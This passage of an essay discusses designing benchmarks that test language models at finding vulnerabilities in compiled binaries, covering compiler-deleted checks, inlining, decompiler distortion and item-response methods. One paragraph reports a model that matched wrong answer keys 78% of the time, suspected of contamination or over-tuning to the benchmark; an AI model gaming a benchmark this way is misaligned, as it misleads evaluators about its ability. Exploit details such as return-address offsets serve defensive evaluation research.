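| GCC 4.2.1 (2007) | kept | O0 | O2 |
| GCC 4.8.1 (2013) | O2 | O2 | O2 |
| Clang 1.0 (2009) | kept | O1 | kept |
| Clang 3.3 (2013) | kept | O1 | O1 |
| MSVC 11 | O1 | kept | kept |

GCC deleted the null check in 2006, kept it in 2007 and deleted it again in 2013. This inconsistency matters for test design, although these compilers are old and might treat a check in a larger program differently. GCC 4.2.1 removed the pointer check even at O0, so the least optimised build isn't always a reliable guide to what the programmer wrote.

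A patch by the computer scientist Julia Lawall fixed the source by moving the read below the check. The kernel's developers also started compiling with an option that tells GCC to keep such checks. Two builds with the same compiler, version, optimisation level, operating system and processor can therefore still differ in whether an attacker can exploit them.

### A password that stays in memory

A compiler can also create a vulnerability from source code that contains no mistake. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005) describes a login program that holds a user's password in memory for a short time, then calls `memset` to overwrite it with zeros before releasing the memory. Because the program never reads the zeros, the compiler deletes the call as unnecessary. The password stays in memory, where another flaw might expose it. Microsoft found a similar vulnerability in 2002,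 during a security review of Windows.

A compiler can remove a `memset` call that clears memory the program is about to give up, even if the program has no undefined behaviour. The C standard governs what a program computes, which does not include the contents of memory it has given up. Linux had this problem in its random number generator. Its developers replaced `memset` with `memzero_explicit`, which was written to stop compilers from removing the call, and later had to patch it twice, once because of GCC and once because of Clang.

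If GCC keeps the password-clearing call at O0 and deletes it at O2, only the O0 build is safe. The two builds could serve as a test pair, like a function and its patched version, but a model could classify both correctly just by recognising the optimisation level. To find the flaw by analysis, it would have to infer that the memory had held a password and detect that nothing cleared it.

### How many such flaws researchers have found

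Wang and colleagues wrote a tool called Stack to find code that compilers may delete because of undefined behaviour. It optimises a program twice, the second time assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs, and reports code that disappears only the second time. Between July 2012 and March 2013 they ran it on widely used software and found 160 new bugs, which developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 44 involved null pointers and 32 were in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues estimated that 40% of the 8,575 Debian packages written in C or C++ contained code that compilers may delete for this reason.

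Only some of the 160 bugs appear at O2 and vanish at O0. Others cause problems at every optimization level, and still others are what Wang and colleagues call time bombs, which caused no problems with any compiler they tested but might with a later one.

In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied only security bugs that compilers introduce. They counted a bug only if the code was safe without optimisation and the compiler was following the language standard. They spent about 1,500 hours reading 4,827 reports from the GCC and Clang bug trackers and the history of Linux patches. They found 122 such bugs, reproduced 34 of them, and grouped all 122 into 48 types. In 60 of the 122, the compiler had deleted code that protected the program, and in 21 it had left sensitive data exposed.

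Neither study shows how often a published vulnerability differs between builds. Xu and colleagues picked their reports by keyword and category, so their figure of 122 out of 4,827 can't be used to estimate the rate in programs generally. The share in a typical benchmark may well be small, because a check that is missing from the source is normally missing from every build. But a researcher can't tell from a CVE entry alone which flaws differ between builds.

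Oh and Kim have since automated part of the search in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*. Their tool makes small changes to known examples, compiles them and runs them on many inputs. It found 23 new cases in LLVM 18. When a check disappears, the tool stops the optimiser at different points until it finds the step responsible. Benchmark designers could use the same method to find which of their builds have lost a check.

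### Labels should describe the binary

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that security analysis should start from the machine code because that is what the computer runs. Source code often allows several behaviours, and the compiler picks one. In one of their examples, a function compares an uninitialized variable with 5, so judging from the source, it could return either 1 or 2. Microsoft's compiler happened to reserve space for the variable by storing a register that already held 5, so in that build the function always returned 1, even though the mistake was still in the source.

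Compilers can remove more serious flaws too. Many Linux distributions build their software with `_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, a protection that works only when optimisation is on. Where the compiler knows the size of a buffer, the protection replaces `memcpy` with a version that stops the program if the data won't fit. In a protected build of `read_name`, a 200-byte name would stop the program instead of overwriting the stack, so an attacker could still crash the program but could no longer take it over this way.

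Sometimes whether a program is flawed depends on the processor it is compiled for. Dividing the most negative 64-bit number by −1 gives a result too large for 64 bits, and the database Postgres checked for this by examining the result after the division. On 32-bit x86 processors, a library function did the division and returned a number that the check could catch. On 64-bit ones, the division instruction stopped the program before it reached the check. The developers had tested this case in 2006 and seen no problem, probably because they had used a 32-bit build, according to Wang and colleagues.

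A benchmark for binaries should therefore label each build by how that build behaves. Labels taken from the source suit a different purpose, such as identifying what the project's programmers need to repair.

A proof that two builds are equivalent wouldn't show that they have the same flaw. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe *translation validation*, a method for trying to show that compiled code correctly implements its source. The C standard allows a compiler to delete both the late null check and the call to `memset`, so the safe and the vulnerable build could both pass.

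Researchers can instead give each build an input that is known to trigger the flaw, but a single input may mislead them. In the decompiled versions of `read_name`, the buffer is named `local_58` at O0 and `auStack_48` at O3. The numbers are hexadecimal and show that the buffer starts 88 bytes before the stored return address at O0 and 72 bytes before it at O3. An 80-byte name would overwrite the return address at O3 but stop eight bytes short of it at O0. A researcher who checks only for crashes might label the O0 build safe, although a longer name would overwrite its return address too. Tools such as AddressSanitizer catch even a one-byte overflow, but they need the compiler to insert extra checks, so they test yet another build.

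### When the flaw moves to another function

Inlining can leave a vulnerable function with no separate copy, as it did with `scm_send` in the Linux kernel. If the compiler copies a vulnerable function, `read_name`, into its only caller, `handle_packet`, a model that correctly names `handle_packet` will be marked wrong when the answer key lists only `read_name`.

If `read_name` is part of a library's public interface, the compiler has to keep a separate version for other programs to call. It may still copy the code into three callers inside the library. Four functions then contain the flaw, and if the answer key lists only one of them, three correct answers are marked wrong.

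These errors occur mostly in optimised builds, so they can look like a failure of transfer. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 flaws at both O0 and O3. If inlining has moved 20 of the flaws at O3, and the model finds those as often as the rest, 16 of its correct answers will not match the key. Its score will fall from 0.80 at O0 to 0.64 at O3. This drop of 0.16 is slightly larger than the decline of 0.12 to 0.15 in the guided searches on ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY.

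Other optimisations make the boundaries between functions harder to find. When a function ends by calling another, the compiler can replace the call with a plain jump, and analysis tools may then misjudge where one function stops and the next begins. Ren and colleagues found such jumps in about 10% of the functions in Coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, when they compiled it with GCC at O3. They also mention that discovRE, a tool that searches binaries for known flaws, was evaluated with inlining switched off. Turning inlining off keeps the answer key accurate, but the test then omits much of what makes release builds difficult.

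A better solution is to build each program with debugging information, which records where the compiler put inlined code, and to note the addresses of the flawed instructions before stripping the file. An answer then counts as correct if it names a function that contains one of those addresses.

### When the decompiler changes the flaw

A model that reads decompiled code depends on the decompiler to preserve the flaw. Conventional decompilers can lose details such as the size of a buffer, which they often have to guess from the distance to the next variable. The compiler may have left a gap between the two, so the guess can be too large. If a 64-byte buffer appears as 72 bytes, a faulty check that allows 70 bytes will look safe.

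Language models that rewrite decompiled code make larger changes. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu and colleagues took 287 vulnerable functions from 94 open-source projects. They compiled and decompiled each function, recompiled the result, and checked whether an input that crashed the original still caused a crash.

LLM4Decompile, a model trained to clean up Ghidra's output, produced code that compiled for 183 of the functions. In 25 of these, about one in seven, the known crash no longer occurred. Ghidra's own output compiled for only 85 functions but kept the crash in all of them, while Hex-Rays' output lost it in three. The comparison is a little unfair to LLM4Decompile, since the functions that compiled only in its version may be harder ones. A missing crash also doesn't prove that a reader could no longer see the flaw.

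However, most of the changes in behavior came from the rewriting. Across the models that rewrote decompiler output, 114 versions of vulnerable functions behaved differently from the original. The conventional decompiler's output was already wrong in only 27 of those cases.

Liu and colleagues trace the differences to details the models invented. Ghidra might show a value as `*(param_1 + 40)`, which is hard to read but specifies little about the value. To turn that into readable C, a model has to supply a name and a type, and the binary may not contain enough information to determine the correct type. Suppose a program stores a length in eight bits, so 256 wraps around to 0 and passes a check it should fail. If the model declares the length as a 32-bit integer, 256 no longer wraps around, and the recompiled program doesn't have the vulnerability.

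Rewriting can add errors too. In one test function, LLM4Decompile changed a comparison to use multiplication instead of division, and the product could overflow a 64-bit integer. The new version passed all ten tests supplied with the function but matched the original on only 66 of 100 new inputs. A detector could then report an overflow that the binary doesn't have.

Successful compilation isn't a reliable check against such changes. All 25 of the crashes that LLM4Decompile lost were in code that compiled. In *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 19,625 decompiled versions of 318 router programs and found that those that compiled scored much higher for overall quality, but this is partly because one component of the score is automatically zero for code that doesn't compile. They also name error handling and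 insufficient boundary checks as details that language models easily lose.

The losses may also vary between builds. Kohli and colleagues found that language models recover source code less well from heavily optimised binaries. If a rewrite loses the flaw only at O3, a researcher who sees only the score would conclude that the detector did not transfer.

### A rule for sorting the effects

Before compiling anything, a researcher can write down the security property that the flaw breaks, such as "the function never writes outside its buffer", and then ask whether any input makes each build break it. If the result differs between builds, they need different labels and can't belong to one item family. The compiler's effect is then part of the construct, because noticing the difference is part of reasoning about compiled code. If the result is the same, the effect is outside the construct and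 shouldn't change how a model's answer is marked.

| Effect | Does the answer change? | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux null check deleted | yes, if the property is "a null pointer never gets past the check" | label each build separately |
| Password clearing deleted | yes | O0 safe, O2 vulnerable |
| Uninitialised variable always holds 5 | yes, if the property is "the result never depends on leftover data" | safe in that build only |
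| `_FORTIFY_SOURCE` stops the long copy | yes | no overflow in the protected build |
| Postgres division on two processors | yes, if the property is "no division stops the program" | label by processor |
| Buffer closer to the return address | no, a longer name breaks both builds | same label |
| Vulnerable function inlined | no | accept any function containing the flaw |
| Flaw lost or added in decompilation | no, the binary hasn't changed | keep the label and correct the text, or exclude the item |

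The property has to be specific. If it is "the function never reads through a null pointer", both Linux builds are flawed and can share a label. If it is the property in the table, only the O2 build is flawed. Either property is reasonable, but the question put to the model has to match the one chosen.

The rule settles only the label, not the difficulty. Two builds can share a label although one is much harder to read.

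It is also easier to show that a build is vulnerable, which takes only one input that breaks the property, than to show that no such input exists and the build is safe. For a deleted check, at least, a researcher can inspect each build's machine code to see whether the comparison is still there.

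## How far do the methods of test design carry over to binaries?

Test makers can learn what a question measures by changing it and watching how the same people respond, or by collecting answers from many people and looking for patterns. Changing the question works even better with binaries and language models than with exams and students. Looking for patterns across models works less well, because there are few capable models and many of them are closely related.

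### Compilers as question writers

A school test maker needs carefully written templates to turn one question into a family of similar questions. For binaries, a build script can automate much of this work. It can compile 100 programs, each with a different flaw, using GCC and Clang at O0 and O2. This gives 400 binaries in which every flaw occurs once with each combination of compiler and optimization level, so an effect of the compiler can't be confused with an effect of the flaw.

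A language model can also answer all 400 questions without learning from the earlier ones, because researchers can start each run in a new session. A human analyst who had found an overflow in the O0 build would remember it when examining the O2 build.

Recompiling usually doesn't change the error messages, how familiar the library is, or the flaw. Researchers have to edit the source to add patched copies and versions with different error messages, and then check which builds contain the flaw.

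Equivalence tests directly measure whether a model can recognise that two programs behave the same despite differences in form. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models pairs of programs and asked whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent. Liu and colleagues say their cross-build benchmark extends this approach to compiled code.

Of the 2,400 pairs in EquiBench, 400 consist of short pieces of assembly, 8 to 29 lines long. Li and colleagues made them with a superoptimiser, a tool that searches for faster instruction sequences and can replace a whole loop with a single instruction. They labelled a pair equivalent if the tool could prove the two versions equivalent, and inequivalent if the versions gave different results in a test. The table shows four models' accuracy on these pairs.

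| Model | Equivalent pairs | Inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0% | 94.5% |

Results from early 2025 are weak evidence about current models, but the lopsided scores show a risk in test design. The models tended to assume that code which looked very different also behaved differently. A model that always answered "different" would get every inequivalent pair right, just as a detector that flags every function would pass any test made only of recompiled vulnerable functions. An equivalence test therefore also needs equivalent pairs, and a detection test also needs functions without flaws.

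### Withholding the code, or the clues

Reading researchers hid the passage to see who could still answer. For binaries, there are two ways to do something similar.

The researcher can give the model only the text of the CVE entry and ask which function is vulnerable and what is wrong with it. If the model names the function and the entry doesn't, the model probably remembers the flaw.

The researcher can also let an agent see a library's strings and imports, and which functions use them, but none of the code. Suppose the agent finds 60 of 100 flawed functions this way, and 80 when it can also read the code. Tuinman's passage dependence index would be 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the code made only a modest difference. Liu and colleagues could easily run this check by switching off the commands that show code, since most of their agents' commands look up stored results.

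Freedle and Kostin's objection to the reading experiments applies here too. An agent that can find a function from its strings may still analyse the code when the code is available. So the researcher should also run the reverse test, hiding the strings and leaving the code.

Swapping strings is more informative than hiding them. If a researcher swaps "bad name checksum" with a message from a harmless function, an agent that relies on the message should now report the harmless function. If the researcher hides the message instead, that agent should only do worse, which could also happen because the code has become harder to read. Rahman and colleagues' experiments with misleading variable names are consistent with this.

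Imports are more difficult because a name like `memcpy` narrows the search but also tells the reader that the program is copying bytes, which is part of the evidence for the flaw. Some messages are evidence too, such as "Name longer than 64 bytes", which suggests that the programmer checked the length. A reading test keeps the passage separate from the questions, whereas the clue and the evidence in a binary can be in the same line. It seems best to hide strings and exported names, leave imports visible, and accept that the experiment won't show how much the imports helped.

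### Predicting difficulty from the build

For binaries, the features in Fischer's model could include the compiler, the optimisation level, whether the compiler inlined the function, and how many functions the library contains. If every flaw occurs in every build, the model can estimate the effects of the settings separately from those of the flaws. A setting with a weight near zero would be an incidental for the language models tested.

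Features of the flaws themselves will probably predict less. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied an extended version of Fischer's model to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 language models, then tried to predict it from nine features of the wording, such as sentence structure and word rarity. These features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. A neural network that processed the whole question, including the answer options, explained about 13%, as did the subject alone.

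Most of what made those questions hard was therefore not in any list of features. The same is probably true of flaws, since whether a model notices a missing check may depend on details of the program that nobody thought to record. Comparing the same flaw across two builds largely avoids this problem, because the program is the same in both.

Paquin and Jain also show how easy it is to overestimate the amount of evidence. Questions on the same subject resemble one another, and allowing for this typically raised the standard errors by a factor of 1.65. Binaries form nested groups, because several builds share a flaw and several flaws share a project, as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

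Item response models, such as Rasch's, have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that they assume answers are independent once the test taker's ability is fixed, and that this can fail even for a language model with no memory of earlier questions. For example, if a test includes four builds of one flaw, a language model that knows the CVE from its training is likely to get all four right, so the four answers contain little more information than one.

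### Few test takers, many of them related

Exam boards can draw on thousands of students who are largely independent of one another. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's study came from a public leaderboard, where people often upload slightly altered copies of the same model. The set contains 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives further reasons why models are not a proper sample of a population. Companies may release only the models that test well, the field changes quickly, and size influences almost every score. Kearns analysed 4,395 models' scores on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and followed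 the models' size fairly closely.

Kearns concludes that this factor stands in for size and is not a real ability. That seems too strong, because larger models may well reason better, in which case a measure of reasoning would also correlate with size. Kearns's own model, which includes size explicitly, predicted scores on held-out puzzles better on average than an existing method. But the difference was not statistically significant, and a single set of puzzles accounted for about 70% of the gain.

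A benchmark for binaries would have the same problem. Large models will probably beat small ones in every build, with or without strings, so scores in different builds will correlate strongly. The correlation wouldn't show what any model relied on.

Choosing less similar models helps a little. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models to look for errors in answer keys, excluding any pair whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Stronger models normally do better on a question, so if they agree with the key less often than weaker ones, the key may be wrong. Checks done mainly by other language models found a wrong key in 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. In a benchmark for binaries, this method might reveal questions where the key lists an inlined function and an answer naming its caller is marked wrong. Running 114 agents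 through hundreds of libraries would be expensive, though.

Land and Bikel also found one model that agreed with the incorrect answer keys 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. They suspect contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, because reasoning would seldom lead to the same mistake as the key. Some CVE records contain mistakes, such as naming the wrong function, and a model that repeats such a mistake has probably read the record.

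### Questions that change more than others

Differential item functioning normally concerns two groups of people who answer the same question. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) instead gave the same models the same questions in different languages, which closely resembles testing one flaw in several builds. They used 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven, with about 100 models for each.

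Models do worse in some languages overall, so a lower score on one question is little evidence that the question itself became harder. Dhar and colleagues therefore took the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages and used them as *anchors* to measure how much harder each language was in general. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than this overall difference would predict.

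After translation, 48.3% of the arithmetic questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions tested differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. Some of these results may be overstated, because the statistical test treats the models as independent and many are probably related. Still, a large share of the arithmetic problems changed in difficulty even though translation leaves the arithmetic unchanged. So if a flaw becomes unusually hard to find in another build, that does not prove that a cue was lost.

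Researchers could use the method to choose which flaws to inspect. They would take flaws with stable difficulty as anchors, estimate how much harder detection generally becomes from O0 to O2, and inspect any flaw whose difficulty rose much more. They might find that a cue had disappeared, or that the compiler had inlined a function or deleted a check. But if the anchors all contain revealing error messages, researchers will underestimate the general increase in difficulty. Testing each flaw separately also takes dozens of models, and Liu and colleagues had five.

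With so few models, it is better to ask one question about all the flaws together, such as whether models do better on flaws published before their training data ended. Newer flaws might be harder for other reasons, but models with different cut-off dates can be compared on the same flaws.

### How many builds a benchmark needs

Generalizability theory separates the sources of variation in scores, and researchers have recently applied it to language models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that an estimate of how much AI systems differ from one another rests on very few systems, however many questions each answers. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between them runs from about a third to eight times the estimate, even if the models were a random sample.

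That paper is about benchmarks that use other language models as judges. It shows that when judges favour different systems, adding questions can't make up for having too few judges. Similarly, if some models do better with one kind of build and others with another, testing more flaws in the same builds won't make up for having too few builds.

In SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.33 points to 4.69 on ordinary builds with identical settings. The order reversed when the programs were protected against analysis, although safety filters may have contributed. Testing a hundred more unprotected programs would have made the first ranking more certain, but no more useful for predicting the ranking on protected programs.

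Researchers also have to decide whether their builds and models are a sample from something larger. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, recommends treating a specific set of models as fixed, which limits the conclusions to those models. The same should apply to a set of four builds, unless the researchers drew them at random from the settings that vendors use.

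This kind of study is easier with language models in one respect, because adding a build, flaw or repetition only requires more runs, whereas a school exam's examiners are much harder to add than its questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find where most of the variation comes from, so that researchers can spend their budget there.

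### Two detectors with the same score

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Two detectors each look for 100 flaws in four builds. Detector A finds 70 flaws in every build and the other 30 in none. Detector B finds 80 flaws in three builds and the other 20 in two. Both succeed in 280 of 400 attempts:

```
A:  70 × 4            = 280
B:  80 × 3  +  20 × 2 = 280
```

| | Detector A | Detector B |
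|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Flaws found in all four builds | 70% | 0% |
| Flaws found in at least one build | 70% | 100% |
| After success in one build, chance of success in another | 100% | 62% |

If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the variance of the 400 results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both detectors. For A, all of it lies between flaws, because the build never matters. For B, the success rate is 0.75 for 80 flaws and 0.50 for the others, so the variance between flaws is only

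```
0.8 × (0.75 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.70)² = 0.01
```

The other 0.20 depends on how B's failures are spread across the builds. B might find all but 30 of the flaws in each build, or it might find every flaw in two builds, 80 in the third and none in the fourth.

| Where the variance lies | A | B, failures spread evenly | B, failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between flaws | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
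| Between builds | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Particular flaws in particular builds, including chance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If B's failures are concentrated in the fourth build, that build probably lacks something B needs or is too hard for it to read. If they are spread evenly, B misses different flaws in different builds, and researchers would have to repeat some runs to learn how much of this is chance. Chance alone would produce a different pattern, though, because a detector with a 70% chance of success on every attempt would find about 24 flaws in all four builds (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and B finds none.

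A's success transfers perfectly, but this doesn't show that A reasons better than B. Its 70 flaws may be the ones with a distinctive error message. If A also reports all 70 patched twins, it hasn't shown that it can tell flawed code from patched code. B might be analysing the code but failing in some builds. If B doesn't raise many false alarms, an auditor who has all four builds might prefer it, because running it on each build would find all 100 flaws.

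### Testing a model's explanation

A convincing explanation from A or B wouldn't settle how it found a flaw. Li and colleagues give an example in which even a correct answer reveals little about a model's reasoning. The o3-mini model correctly judged two programs for graphics processors to be equivalent. One of them uses two synchronisation commands, which make parallel threads wait for each other. Li and colleagues deleted one command, then the other, and each deletion introduced a bug. The model still called both altered programs equivalent to the original. When they hinted that synchronisation commands were missing, it recognised both bugs and explained them accurately. The example covers only one model and two bugs, but it shows that an accurate explanation can depend on a hint about where to look.

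An explanation is better evidence when it makes a prediction that researchers can check. If a model says that `read_name` overflows because nothing limits the length to 64 bytes, they can ask for the shortest name that causes the overflow, which should be 65 bytes. If they then enlarge the buffer to 256 bytes, recompile the program and ask again in a new session, the answer should change to 257. The crash-triggering programs in Kim, Lee and colleagues' Windows study were an even stricter check. To learn how a model found the function, researchers still need the record of its searches and the experiments with hidden and swapped strings.

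### An experiment that combines the checks

The following design is a synthesis of the methods above, and nobody appears to have run it in full. It would include:

- 100 flaws, half in public libraries and half in private programs of similar size and complexity;
- four builds of each, from GCC and Clang at O0 and O2, with a check that each build contains the flaw;
- a patched twin of every build;
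- three versions of the strings: original, hidden, and swapped with those of a harmless function;
- a guided search with a description of the flaw, and an unguided search without one.

Each detector would need 100 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 runs, or 6,000 if a randomly chosen quarter were repeated to measure chance variation. Spence and colleagues put the cost of 16,768 attempts in their internal evaluation at about $566,000, or $34 each. At that rate, testing one leading model would cost about $200,000. Running a small model on the researchers' own computers would be much cheaper. If every run took 77 seconds, the median in Liu and colleagues' sample, the 6,000 runs would take about 130 hours on one machine.

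The detector must be allowed to report no flaw, or the patched twins are useless. An answer counts as correct if it names any function that contains the flawed instructions. A patched library may still have other flaws, so in the unguided search the detector is wrong only if it reports the one that the patch fixed. For each binary, the detector also answers an easy control question, such as the size of a buffer, in a separate session so that the question doesn't give it a hint.

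| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Finds the flaw in all builds, clears the twins, isn't misled by swapped strings, and does as well on private programs | reasoning about the flaw, or recognising a general flaw pattern |
| Finds the function in all builds but also reports the twins | finding the function without judging the flaw |
| Reports the harmless function after the strings are swapped | reliance on messages |
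| Does well on public programs with strings hidden, but badly on private ones | memory of the program or its CVE |
| Fails in some builds and also fails the control questions there | difficulty reading the code |
| Fails in the same builds every time but passes the control questions | a build-specific cue, or a shallow rule about what counts as a check |
| Gives different answers when the same run is repeated | chance, so no conclusion about the build |
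| Succeeds in guided search but not in unguided search | ability to find a described flaw, but not to discover one |

One detector will probably produce several of these results, so counting the flaws in each row is more useful than giving the detector a single label. Several rows also have more than one possible explanation. The private programs need particular care, because any flaws the researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than those programmers make by accident.

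### Does it matter how a detector finds a flaw?

Many security teams would say that it doesn't matter how a model finds a flaw, because an overflow needs fixing whether the model traced a length or recognised an error message. For finding published flaws, a detector that relies on messages may be the best choice, because it is fast and cheap to run. Hiding the strings in a test would make that detector look worse than it is in practice.

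Two detectors with the same test score can perform differently on programs unlike those in the test, depending on how they find flaws. Suppose detectors C and D each find 70 of 100 flaws in public libraries. C finds 60 by recognising the library and 10 by analysing the code, while D finds all 70 by analysis. In new firmware that neither model has seen but is equally hard to analyse, D should still find about 70 in 100. C might find only 10, or somewhat more if it can analyse some of the flaws that it previously recognised.

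Researchers can reasonably test both detectors on unfamiliar software and ignore how they work if such a test is available and resembles the software the user cares about. But unfamiliar programs take a lot of work to write, they may not stay unfamiliar, and no collection will cover everything a user meets later. If researchers know that C depends on recognition, they can predict which programs it will fail on before anyone has relied on it. They can also predict how someone might deceive it, for example by rewording an error message, which takes a few seconds and leaves the program just as vulnerable.
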